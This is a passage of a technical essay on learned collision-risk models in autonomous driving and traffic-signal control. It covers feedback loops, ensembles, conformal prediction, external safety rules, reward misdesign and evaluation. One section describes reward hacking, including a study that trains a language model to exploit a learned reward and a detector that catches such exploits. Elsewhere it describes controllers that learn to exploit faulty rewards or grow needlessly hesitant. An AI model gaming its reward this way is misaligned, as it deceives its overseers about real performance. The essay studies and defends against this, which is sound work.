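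Suppose 10,000 vehicles a day use a main street with a risk of 2 collisions per million trips, and 1,000 use a side street with a risk of 1 per million. Over 1,000 days, that makes 21 expected collisions. Routing based on a shared risk model then moves 3,000 vehicles a day from the main street to the side street. If the risks per trip stayed the same, the total would fall to 18. But if the risk per trip rises in proportion to traffic, because each vehicle meets more others, the side street's risk quadruples to 4 per million, the main street's falls to 1.4, and the total rises to about 26.

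Each driver who switched chose the street with the lower predicted risk, but the harm came from many vehicles reacting to the same prediction. Moving only about 800 vehicles would have reduced the total slightly, to about 20. After the next update, the main street would look safer, and the model might send everyone back.

Hardt mentions a familiar version of this effect, in which drivers follow a traffic forecast to a recommended route and jam it. The example concerns congestion rather than collisions. If several companies retrained their models on the same city's traffic, they would also affect one another's data. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, describes results showing that several learners retraining simultaneously can still converge under suitable conditions. As with a single model, convergence would not make the resulting traffic safe.

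### People who adapt

Road users may also learn how cautious vehicles behave. Pedestrians who find that automated cars nearly always stop might step out in front of them more often, and drivers might cut in more closely. A controller retrained on this behaviour could become even more cautious and so encourage more of the same behaviour. This too is conjecture. The simulated road users in the experiments by Dong and Guo and by Qu and colleagues follow preset rules or recorded paths, so they could not learn in this way.

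*Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how people react to imperfect warnings. In a driving simulator, 36 people drove through a roundabout in a car that warned them of imminent crashes, but the warnings could come earlier or later than intended. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a group with small or large timing errors.

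People in the group with small errors trusted the system more, and their trust grew over time, while trust fell in the group with large errors. Within the large-error group, larger errors were also associated with less safe driving. The sample was small, and the study tested mistimed warnings rather than false ones, in a simulator. The results still suggest that the effect of a warning depends on the warnings that came before it.

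Drivers' trust in the system matters for retraining because it can change how accurate the risk model appears, even if its predictions stay the same. A driver who has stopped trusting the system may ignore a correct warning and crash, which would confirm the prediction. If the driver had braked and avoided the collision, the prediction would have looked wrong.

### Training the risk model and the policy together

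When the risk model and the policy train together, each changes what the other has to learn. The risk model learns to predict how dangerous situations are under the current policy, and the policy then changes in response to those predictions.

Dong and Guo balance the training data so that half of each batch comes from collisions, however rare collisions have become. As a result, the model's prediction for the same true risk can change during training. Suppose that 30% of runs end in a collision early in training and 3% later, and that each batch contains only recent runs. By the earlier formula for balanced data, the model would output 11% for a true risk of 5% early in training and 63% later. Dong and Guo's risk model also trains on older runs, which reduces this change. But the controller also learns from old risk ratings, which can be on different scales. Correcting each prediction for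 the balancing and recalculating stored rewards would avoid this mismatch.

Joint training also corrects underestimates more easily than overestimates. If the model estimates the risk of a turn at 0.1% when it is really 3%, the car turns, collides about once in 33 attempts and produces the missing examples. If the model overestimates the risk, the car waits and never produces the examples that would show the turn was safe. Dong and Guo's learning method reduces this problem by rewarding some randomness in the controller's actions. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a public street it would mean deliberately trying manoeuvres with a high predicted risk.

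In SAFER, the risk model learns from its own planner's driving. After the initial training, Qu and colleagues ran the system for another million steps, or 27.8 hours, in four simulated towns, updating the model 32 times after every 256 steps. Half of the data in each update came from the original recordings, so the model kept training on crashes that the planner had learned to avoid. The model also received the car's actions, so it could distinguish a situation that was already safe from one that was safe only because the car braked.

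The planner used a copy of the risk model that moved a tenth of the way towards the latest version after every 256 steps, which kept the planner's goal from changing abruptly. Qu and colleagues kept the long-term value estimates fixed, because the expert who had supplied them was unavailable during this driving and the system might otherwise have learned from its own mistakes.

One tested version updated only the dynamics, the part of the world model that predicts how the scene will change. Another also updated the predictions of reward and collision risk.

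| Parts updated | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Drives that ended stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.8% |
| Dynamics only | 14.7 | 22.7 | 8.3% |
| Dynamics, reward and risk, after half a million steps | 10.8 | 20.7 | 11.0% |
| Dynamics, reward and risk, after a million steps | 8.8 | 20.6 | 6.6% |

Updating only the dynamics slightly increased pedestrian collisions, but the increase is within the variation between repeated tests. Updating the reward and risk predictions as well reduced pedestrian collisions by 31%. A planner can predict the next scene better and still choose badly if its reward and risk predictions are outdated. The experiment does not show whether the reward or the risk prediction mattered more, because no version updated only one of them. Each version was also trained only once, so chance in training could explain part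 of the difference.

Halfway through the run, most of the reduction in collisions had happened, but the car got stuck more than twice as often as before. The second half removed most of this extra hesitation. Stopping such a process early could therefore leave a city with a more hesitant controller than letting it finish.

The driving score rose by 0.07 on the 50 routes in the towns where the system had trained, but it did not change in two towns that were not in the training data.

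## Which safeguards limit the harm of a wrong prediction?

Safeguards catch some wrong predictions, particularly those on which several models disagree. They are much less effective when every model makes the same error. A fixed rule outside the learner can still prevent a crash, but only if someone foresaw the hazard. Most safeguards also make vehicles wait longer.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

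An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. In the usual method, described in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), engineers train the same kind of network several times from different random starting values and average the predictions. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little, so the spread of their predictions measures uncertainty. According to the review, ensembles beat rival methods in several benchmarks, both at calibration and at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but their lead narrows once engineers calibrate each model separately.

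For $M$ risk models, the average prediction and the disagreement are

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat p_m, \qquad u = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\hat p_m - \bar p)^2$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formulas for models that predict the next state. It suggests planning more conservatively, forecasting fewer steps or collecting more data where disagreement is high. A pessimistic controller could replace $\bar p$ with $\bar p + c\sqrt{u}$, where $c$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose five models predict collision risks of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 1.2% for turning left now. The average is 0.4%, but with $c = 2$ the pessimistic score is about 1.2%. If the controller vetoes actions with a risk above 1%, it would allow the turn using the average but block it using the pessimistic score.

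The pessimistic score works only if the models make different errors. If all five trained on the same recordings with few motorcycles, they may all predict a 0.1% risk for a gap with a true risk of 3%, and the pessimistic score would also be 0.1%. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), ten networks predicted how a bumper beam deforms in a crash, with an average error of about 3%. At one point on the beam, they agreed closely but erred in the same direction, and the true value lay within two standard deviations of their average only 5% of the time.

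The models' disagreement may also rise too little as their prediction error grows. In a simulated task outside driving, *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested an ensemble on actions unlike those in its training data. After ten steps, the prediction error was 2.6 times as large as for familiar actions, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. By step 50, the models disagreed less than they did on familiar actions. Ensembles of large driving models may have a further problem, because developers often adapt every member from one pre-trained model. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that such members tend to be too similar for the ensemble to help much.

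Planning with an ensemble of models does not guarantee better decisions. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) simulated a robot crossing an arena with 12 obstacles. The robot collided in 38% of runs when it planned with an ensemble of three models, compared with 18% when it used a single, less accurate model.

Pessimism about uncertain predictions makes a car overcautious if uncertainty rarely coincides with danger. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 most uncertain moments in a set of simulated drives. The car was interacting with other road users in 83 of them, so the signal pointed to difficult situations. But only 7 of the 100 scenes included a collision, and 9 others included unsafe driving. A car that stopped at all 100 moments would have stopped in 84 scenes where nothing went wrong, although slowing down might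 have been sensible in some of them.

Training on more crashes can also make a model too pessimistic. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested for this with a world model that had learned to generate collisions. The model predicted a collision in 86% of futures generated from half a second before a real crash, compared with 8% for routine clips from the same video collection and at most 1% for ordinary driving data. A planner that generated one future per manoeuvre and rejected every predicted collision would thus discard at most 1% to 8% of safe manoeuvres, depending on the data, which is tolerable if it has many others to choose from.

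### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a prediction and sets its size from errors measured on separate data. To apply it to pedestrians, engineers take $N$ recorded paths that the model did not train on, predict each path, and note the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. They sort these errors and use the $k$-th smallest as the margin, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

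and the brackets mean rounding up. The next pedestrian then stays within the margin with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 recorded paths and $\alpha$ = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model simply gets a wide margin.

A 90% guarantee is weak for collision avoidance, but a 99.999% guarantee requires at least 99,999 recorded paths. The probability is also an average over all pedestrians. If children make up 5% of them, the margin could reach 90% overall while covering about 92% of the adults' paths and only half of the children's.

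The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new case comes from the same source as the recorded ones, so that any ordering of them is equally likely. A controller that changes its policy can violate this condition. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular problem in which the margin affects how the car drives, the car's driving affects how pedestrians walk, and their walking determines the correct margin.

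Their solution adds an allowance for the pedestrians' reaction to each policy update. Let $m_j$ be the current margin and $q_j$ the margin that the latest data call for. The next margin has to satisfy

$$m_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|m_{j+1} - m_j|$$

where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on how much pedestrians' paths change when the margin changes. If the current margin is 2 metres, the data call for 1 metre and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the next margin is 1.33 metres. The car can therefore become less cautious only gradually.

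Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this with a simulated pedestrian who moved away from the car, while the predictor assumed that the pedestrian would ignore it. The target was to cover 90% of the pedestrian's paths. A margin fixed at the start covered almost none of them. Recalculating the margin after each update, but without the allowance, also covered almost none at first and recovered later. With the allowance, coverage stayed on target. The result shows that the ordinary guarantee fails more clearly than it shows a safety benefit, because a pedestrian who leaves the margin by backing away from the car is in little danger. In a second experiment, with simulated drones, there were no collisions under any of the methods.

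The method also needs a starting margin that is already safe and a correct value of $\kappa$, which would be hard to establish for real pedestrians. The drones started with a margin of 8 metres, which later shrank to about 1 metre. A car that started with the same 8-metre margin would rarely turn across a busy pedestrian crossing.

### STREAM-RL and its "safety rate"

*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) combines both techniques in a traffic-signal controller called STREAM-RL. A graph network forecasts traffic in small areas of a city, giving more weight to neighbouring areas whose forecasts are more certain. A conformal step then turns each forecast into a range. For forecasts one hour ahead on Beijing taxi data, the ranges contained the true value 91.4% of the time, against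 a target of 90%.

The signal controller receives these forecasts, their uncertainty and alerts about unusual traffic. It also plans with an ensemble of five world models, and its reward falls when uncertainty is high.

Its main safeguard is a Lyapunov condition, an idea from control theory. A Lyapunov function $L(s)$ gives each traffic state a number that grows with its distance from a desired state, here uncongested traffic. The controller should choose actions for which

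$$\mathbb{E}[L(s')] - L(s) \le -\eta\,v(s) + \delta$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $v(s)$ is the amount by which traffic currently exceeds the controller's limits, $\eta$ sets how fast it must recover, and $\delta$ is a small tolerance. If $v$ is 10, $\eta$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 1, the expected value of $L$ has to fall by at least 4. Chandra and colleagues prove that the average excess eventually stays below $\delta/\eta$, or 2 in this example, if the world model's error is small enough.

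The measured error was 0.074, below the required 0.089. However, this is an average over test data, and a controller can favor states where the model's errors are larger. The required decrease in $L$ also occurred only 92.3% of the time.

| Controller | Runs without a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard learner | 69% | 12.8 |
| STREAM-RL without the Lyapunov condition | 71.4% | 16.2 |
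| STREAM-RL without uncertainty as an input | 88.0% | 11.8 |
| Full STREAM-RL | 95.2% | 15.1 |

The Lyapunov condition accounts for most of the improvement and reduces reward only slightly. But the "safety rate" of 95.2% is the share of simulated runs in which the average queue was at most 50 vehicles, the longest wait was at most 120 seconds, and throughput was at least 80% of a baseline. None of these criteria concerns collisions. Shorter queues may reduce rear-end conflicts, as in Essa's experiments, but the flow-only learner tested by Du and colleagues reduced delay while more than tripling collisions.

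Limits like these would still be useful alongside a collision forecast. A signal controller that overestimates risk may hold traffic at red for too long, and a 120-second limit would restrict that harm. The experiment covered a grid of only 16 junctions, so it does not show whether the limits would work across a city.

### Rules outside the learner

A rule outside the learner checks each action against a fixed standard, whatever risk the model predicts. For cars, the best-known standard is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules that the company Mobileye published in 2017. Its rule for following another car assumes that the leader brakes hard and that the follower responds late and brakes more gently. Leaving out the possibility that the follower speeds up before responding, the minimum gap is

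$$d_{\min} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

where $v$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the follower and the leader, $t$ is the response time, and $b$ and $b_f$ are their braking rates. At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with a half-second response and braking rates of 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 19 metres. If both cars brake at 8, it is 7 metres. The designer's assumption about braking therefore has a large effect on road capacity, and a car that leaves 19 metres in city traffic will often have to slow down again because someone has moved into the gap.

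The rule prevents rear-end collisions as long as its assumptions hold and the sensors detect the car ahead. But it estimates risk poorly. In the simulated-crash comparison described earlier, formal safe-distance rules ranked dangerous situations barely better than chance.

Traffic signals have a simpler and more independent safeguard, the conflict monitor. This separate device in the roadside cabinet measures the voltages on the signal circuits and compares them with a fixed list of movements that may have green at the same time. If two conflicting greens appear, the monitor overrides the controller and sets the lights flashing. It uses no traffic data, so a wrong risk prediction cannot affect it. If the monitor trips by mistake, drivers must treat the junction as a stop or give-way junction until someone resets the equipment, which can cause long delays.

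A conflict monitor cannot prevent collisions that happen under legal signals. It allows a driver to turn left into oncoming traffic on an ordinary green, and it does not detect a car that runs a red light. Turn-protection rules like those in SafeLight cover some of these cases but lead to longer waits.

### Editing a policy so that the car can recover

A check can block a dangerous action too late, or leave the car in a situation that its driving program can't handle. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, November 2026) addresses this problem by dividing situations into groups. The feasible set contains the situations in which the original driving program will keep the car safe indefinitely. In the recoverable set, that program would eventually crash or leave the road, but other actions could bring the car safely back to the feasible set.

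Guan and Li leave the original policy unchanged and train a second network to correct its planned path. Two more networks estimate whether the situation is feasible ($F$) and whether it is recoverable ($G$). Training sets $G$ to 1 in the feasible set and 0 after a crash. Elsewhere, $G$ is slightly less than its value in the best situation the car can reach next, so faster recoveries score higher. The corrections start when $F$ falls below 0.3 and $G$ is at least 0.1, and they stop when $F$ exceeds 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 prevents small changes in $F$ from repeatedly switching the corrections on and off.

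The method was tested in 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. The original policy crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of them.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios made unsafe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Edited | 117 | 13 | 140 |
| Retrained with ordinary reinforcement learning | 111 | 593 | 726 |

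The edited policy fixed 48% of the unsafe scenarios but failed in 13 that had been safe, so the net reduction in unsafe scenarios was 43%. Ordinary retraining on the same unsafe scenarios fixed almost as many but caused failures in far more of the safe ones.

The corrections had little effect on ordinary driving. They were active for 1.2% of the time in the originally safe scenarios, and the average scores for comfort, efficiency and rule compliance changed by less than half a point. The corrections can also speed the car up. In one case, another vehicle was about to enter the car's path, and the car avoided a collision by accelerating from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second as it approached a red light, which an external rule might have forbidden.

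Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe if every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or recoverable set. The proof assumes exact knowledge of both sets and of how the scene will develop. The actual system estimates both with neural networks trained on drives of limited length, so the guarantee does not apply to it, as the 127 unrepaired scenarios show.

### When the prediction is missing or out of range

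The corrections also stay off when the car seems both unsafe and unable to recover. The original policy then remains in control, although hard braking might reduce the impact speed. A complete system needs a separate fallback for these cases and for when the risk model gives no usable prediction.

A missing prediction should never count as zero risk. An old prediction is almost as bad as a missing one, because a car travelling at 14 metres per second covers 7 metres in half a second. The controller can discard predictions that exceed an age limit. Detecting an input outside the model's range is harder. Disagreement between the models in an ensemble may help, but it can stay low on unfamiliar inputs, as the experiments above show. Simple limits on speed, weather or road type are cruder, but they do not depend on a neural network detecting unfamiliar inputs.

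The right fallback depends on where the car is. At the stop line it can wait, and on an open road it can slow down and leave a larger gap. Halfway through a left turn, it should usually clear the junction, because stopping would leave it in the path of oncoming traffic. Always braking would therefore sometimes be more dangerous, although it would be simpler to test.

A signal controller has an easier fallback, because it can return to its ordinary timings after completing the current yellow and all-red periods. The main drawback is delay. In the test by Du and colleagues, fixed timings delayed cars by about 11 seconds more on average than the learned controller with a rule-based veto.

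### Defences against reward hacking

The safeguards so far act mainly on single decisions. Other methods try to stop a controller from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

Opryshko and colleagues filter the experiences the controller learns from. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their software trains two temporary copies of the controller, one with the experience and one without it. It scores both copies using what the controller has already learned about rewards, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. In four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, none of them involving driving, the method prevented reward hacking and performed about as well as training on the true reward. In the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

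The filter needs initial data without reward hacking, and it fails if the controller already assigns a high value to the exploit. A risk model that has always underestimated the danger to motorcyclists would produce no unexpected reward, so the filter would let the error through.

Another approach keeps the new policy close to a trusted one. *Correlated Proxies* penalises differences in how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train against the worst true reward that is still consistent with the imperfect one. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the trusted policy, the true improvement is at least

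$$\rho\,g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

where $g$ is the gain in the imperfect reward and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy departs from the trusted one. Both the improvement and $g$ are in standard deviations. With $\rho$ = 0.3 and $g$ = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.12 if $\chi^2$ is 4.25. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the bound falls to −0.35, so the new policy might be worse than the old one.

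One of their five tests was a traffic simulation in which the imperfect reward used speed instead of journey time. Their method achieved a similar true reward to the one from *Correlated Proxies* and had better worst-case results. The bound does not cover situations that the trusted policy never reaches. Staying close to a trusted policy can also prevent real improvements. Opryshko and colleagues found one grid world in which no penalty strength favoured the desired behaviour over both the trusted policy and the exploit.

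In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one language model to exploit a learned reward and a second network to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. Among highly rewarded answers, the reward model gave genuine ones an average score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, while the detector gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The work covers only language models, but engineers could try something similar in a driving simulator by rewarding a car for crashing while its predicted risk stays low. The simulator would record each crash, so finding the exploits would not require human judgement. No one has shown that any of these defences works on a learned collision forecast.

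### Why a check needs its own data

Suppose a risk model and a second check each miss 1% of dangerous gaps. If their errors are independent, both miss one dangerous gap in 10,000. If half of each one's misses have a shared cause, such as a type of motorcycle missing from the training data, both miss about one in 200. Joint misses are then about 50 times as common as the separate error rates suggest, so the second check is much less useful.

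Shared training data are a common cause of such failures. Beigi and colleagues found that comparing two reward models did little to expose certain exploits, and they attribute this to biases in the data both models learned from. Shared processing can also cause two networks to fail together. In Guan and Li's system, the network that judges whether a situation is feasible receives its input from the original driving model's encoder. If that encoder fails to register a cyclist, the feasibility check probably fails too.

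A more independent check would use different sensors, such as radar alongside a camera, and a physical rule instead of a learned score. It would also use different labels or none, because a second model trained on the same near-stops would confuse them with crashes too. Engineers can measure how much the two checks still overlap by counting the simulated collisions that both miss.

Two independent checks block more safe turns than one, because their false alarms fall on different turns. If each of two independent checks wrongly blocks 2% of safe turns, together they block about 4%. If each block lasts four seconds, the average delay is only 0.16 seconds per turn. But if a false alarm lasts as long as the car stands there, about one car in 25 never turns, and it blocks everyone behind it in the turning lane. Letting the car give up after a set time and take another route would limit that harm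 without weakening either check.

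## What can simulation and recorded traffic show before deployment?

Simulation can expose many of a controller's failures and show whether a risk signal helps the controller. Recorded traffic can show how well a risk model predicts what happened to earlier drivers. Neither gives a reliable crash rate for a new controller, because recordings show only the results of other drivers' choices, and simulated road users do not behave quite like real ones.

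### Accurate on recordings, poor at driving

An open-loop test scores predictions or planned paths on fixed recordings. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change what happens next. A controller that does well in open-loop tests can still do badly in closed-loop tests.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes three steering programs trained by the driver-assistance company comma.ai. The one that learned only by imitating recordings had the smallest average error on 1,500 new recordings, 0.361 compared with 0.369 and 0.394 for the other two. But in a simulator, where each test began with the car slightly out of position, it settled into its lane in only 5 of 24 tests and completed 8 of 20 lane changes. The other two had practised in simulation, and each passed at least 43 of the 44 tests. Small steering errors take a car to positions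 that human drivers rarely reach, so a program that has only copied human drivers has not learned to recover from them.

A risk model can fail in the same way if the new controller turns into gaps that human drivers refused.

Recordings are still useful for screening. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for systems tested both on recordings and in closed loop. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance. A composite score that covers collisions, staying on the road and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it across eight systems. The collision component alone reached only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. The system with the best collision component came fifth in closed loop. Because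 the closed-loop score also penalizes slow driving, these results do not show that the collision component fails to predict collisions.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends using at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

### Checking the reward before training

Designers can find some errors in a reward function before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al.) proposes eight checks for such errors and applies them to rewards from 19 papers. For each check, the table adds an example of the problem in a reward that uses predicted risk.

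| Problem to look for | Example with predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Hints that change the best policy | A plain risk penalty makes waiting better than a turn that the designer would accept |
| Preferences that people would reject | Crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | Driving scores higher than parking even with a crash every few kilometres |
| Loopholes | The car stops where a van hides the pedestrian crossing |
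| Missing outcomes | Delay to the cars behind costs nothing |
| Outcomes counted twice | The risk penalty and the collision penalty cover the same crash |
| Tuning by trial and error | The designer adjusts the risk weight until one controller drives well in one simulator |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits the length of a time step, so readers cannot tell how often the penalty applies |

The easiest test checks whether a collision lowers the reward. An engineer takes one simulated step, changes only the collision record from "no" to "yes", and recalculates the reward. A test like this would have revealed the wrong sign in Fan's printed formula and in the risk term of Dong and Guo's formula.

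The engineer should also compare the totals for whole runs, because a collision often ends the run and stops all other penalties. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each second of delay and 50 for a collision. A car that still has to wait 60 seconds then receives a smaller total penalty by crashing at once, unless the reward for arriving makes up the difference.

Knox and colleagues compare a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Of nine published rewards that they could test this way, seven gave the crash the higher total. The crash rates mentioned earlier, at which a reward starts to favour parking, come from a similar comparison. If $G$ is the total reward and $q$ is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

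$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Since each crash happens halfway, the distance driven per crash at that point is

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

Suppose the reward is +1 for arriving, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving, $q$, is 10/11, or ten successful trips for each crash. With trips of 5 km, driving has the higher expected reward as long as the car crashes less than once every 52.5 km.

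Real drivers do far better. Fan cites US government figures of more than 2.7 million injuries a year in traffic collisions. Americans drive about 5.2 trillion km a year, so there is roughly one injury for every 2 million km. To make parking score higher than driving that crashes more than once in that distance, the collision penalty would have to be about 400,000 times the reward for arriving.

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed 4,666 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, to which road safety standards hardly apply.

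The usual objection to a heavy penalty is that the car may learn to stand still before it learns to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or gradually raising the penalty to its intended value during training.

### Controllers that differ only in the risk signal

Once the reward passes these checks, engineers can test whether the risk signal itself helps. They train several controllers with the same network, traffic, training time and reward weights, and change only the source of the signal.

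| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Real risk model and no signal | The total effect of adding the model |
| Real model and shuffled predictions | The value of knowing which moments are dangerous |
| Shuffled predictions and no signal | The effect of an extra penalty or input that carries no information |
| Perfect signal and real model | The harm done by the model's errors |
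| Perfect signal and no signal | The most that any risk model could achieve with this controller |

If even a perfect risk signal brings no improvement, a better risk model will not help, and engineers should change how the controller uses the signal.

In a simulator, engineers can get close to a perfect risk signal by copying the current situation many times, taking the same action in each copy and counting the collisions. With 10,000 copies and a true risk of 1%, the estimate is typically off by about 0.1 percentage points. The signal should be the probability of a collision rather than the outcome of the actual run, because no model could predict whether a particular driver will look up. This probability also depends on what the controller does next, so the engineers have to recalculate it as the policy changes. These calculations are slow, which limits the method to a few junctions.

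To shuffle the predictions, the engineers give each moment a prediction from a randomly chosen moment in another run. The predictions keep the same average and spread but no longer indicate danger. In a reward, they act much like a fixed penalty for every second, which may make the car hurry. In a planner, each candidate manoeuvre needs its own shuffled value, because a penalty that is the same for all of them would not affect the choice. The controller proposed earlier, with a heavier collision penalty, would also be a useful comparison.

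The last group of controllers receives the perfect signal with known errors added:

$$\ln\frac{\tilde p_t}{1-\tilde p_t} = \ln\frac{p_{t-d}}{1-p_{t-d}} + b + \sigma\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $p$ is the true risk, with zeros replaced by a tiny positive number, and $\tilde p$ is the risk that the controller receives. The delay is $d$ steps, $b$ is the bias, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the random noise $\varepsilon$. Working with the log-odds keeps $\tilde p$ between 0 and 1. For example, a bias of −2.3 turns a true risk of 2% into about 0.2%.

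Engineers should vary one error at a time. They should compare noise that changes at every step with noise that lasts for a whole encounter, and a bias that affects everyone with one that affects only motorcyclists.

For each kind of error, a graph should plot collisions per 1,000 trips against the size of the error. A second graph should show delay, because a model that overestimates risk may cause waiting instead of collisions. The curves may have sharp steps. Suppose a controller vetoes any turn with a predicted risk above 1%, and turns into a certain kind of gap have a true risk of 2%. If the model underestimates that risk by 40%, the controller still vetoes those turns, but if it underestimates the risk by 60%, the controller allows all of them.

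Researchers can then plot the real model's measured error on the same graph. If it falls on a flat part of the curve, a more accurate model would bring little benefit, but if it falls just before a sharp rise, a slight loss of accuracy could be dangerous. If the real model causes many more collisions than the curve predicts for an error of that size, its errors probably cluster in dangerous situations, a pattern that artificial noise does not reproduce.

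Koran and colleagues ran a small part of this experiment when they compared a noisy collision score with a cleaner one and with none.

### Counting crashes, delay and blocked trips

A single score can hide the results that matter most. In the CARLA tests by Qu and colleagues, the driving score is multiplied by 0.5 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle and 0.7 for each red light the car runs, regardless of the speed of any impact. Running two red lights therefore leaves 49% of the score, slightly less than the 50% left after hitting a pedestrian.

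Engineers should therefore report collisions separately for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in vehicles, with impact speed as a measure of severity. They should also report average delay and the share of trips on which the car got stuck. Collisions per kilometre are more informative than collisions per attempted trip, because a car that gets stuck at the start of half its trips will have about half as many collisions per trip as an equally safe car that never gets stuck.

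The simulator should count actual contacts and not reuse the risk formula from training.

Chance affects both the traffic in a test and the training of the network, so engineers should run each test with several traffic seeds and train each controller several times. In CARLA, Qu and colleagues repeated each test with three traffic seeds but did not retrain the networks. Without the risk penalty, their planner hit 20.6 pedestrians per 100 km, with a standard deviation of 5.0 across the traffic seeds. In the London crash forecasts, changing only the training seed changed one network's score by up to 36 points. Running all controllers on the same routes with the same traffic seeds makes small differences easier to detect.

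Training SAFER further on its own driving raised its driving score by 0.16 on ten new routes in a familiar town, although ten routes are too few to be conclusive. The same training did not help in unfamiliar towns, which are a harder test.

### Estimating a new policy from old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform, using data from an old one. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require running the new policy. Another is that the recorded road users were real and reacted to what the recorded car did.

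The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a run with $H$ decisions is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\mu_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and the estimated collision probability over $n$ runs is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ended in a collision and 0 if not. If the old policy chose "go" half the time and the new one would choose it 90% of the time, a run with a single "go" has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a run with a single "wait" has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

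The weights average 1, but their variance grows exponentially because they multiply. In this example, the variance after $H$ decisions is $1.64^H - 1$.

| Decisions in a run | Largest weight | Variance of the weights | Runs needed to average the weights to within about 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 64 |
| 10 | 357 | 140 | 14,000 |
| 50 | 5.8 trillion | 55 billion | 5.5 trillion |

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 50 decisions in five seconds. By then, nearly all the runs have weights close to zero, and the estimate depends on a few runs with very large weights. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some assumptions, the estimate's variance grows at least exponentially with the number of decisions.

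One remedy is to weight individual situations instead of whole runs. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) does this by estimating how often the new policy would reach each situation at each step, which avoids multiplying all the earlier ratios. However, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that for runs of limited length, two common alternatives to weighting whole runs do not always reduce the variance.

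Weighting cannot make up for actions that are missing from the data. If the recorded drivers never turned into a one-second gap, the old probability in the formula is zero, and the recordings cannot show what would happen after such a turn. Engineers also have to estimate the old probabilities for human drivers, because nobody recorded how likely each driver was to turn.

Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, measure the mismatch between the data and the new policy as

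$$\Psi = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

where $d_{\text{new}}$ is the share of time that the new policy would spend in each combination of situation and action, and $q$ is that combination's share of the data. A perfect match gives 1. If the new policy spends 10% of its time on something that makes up 0.1% of the data, that combination alone adds $0.1^2/0.001 = 10$.

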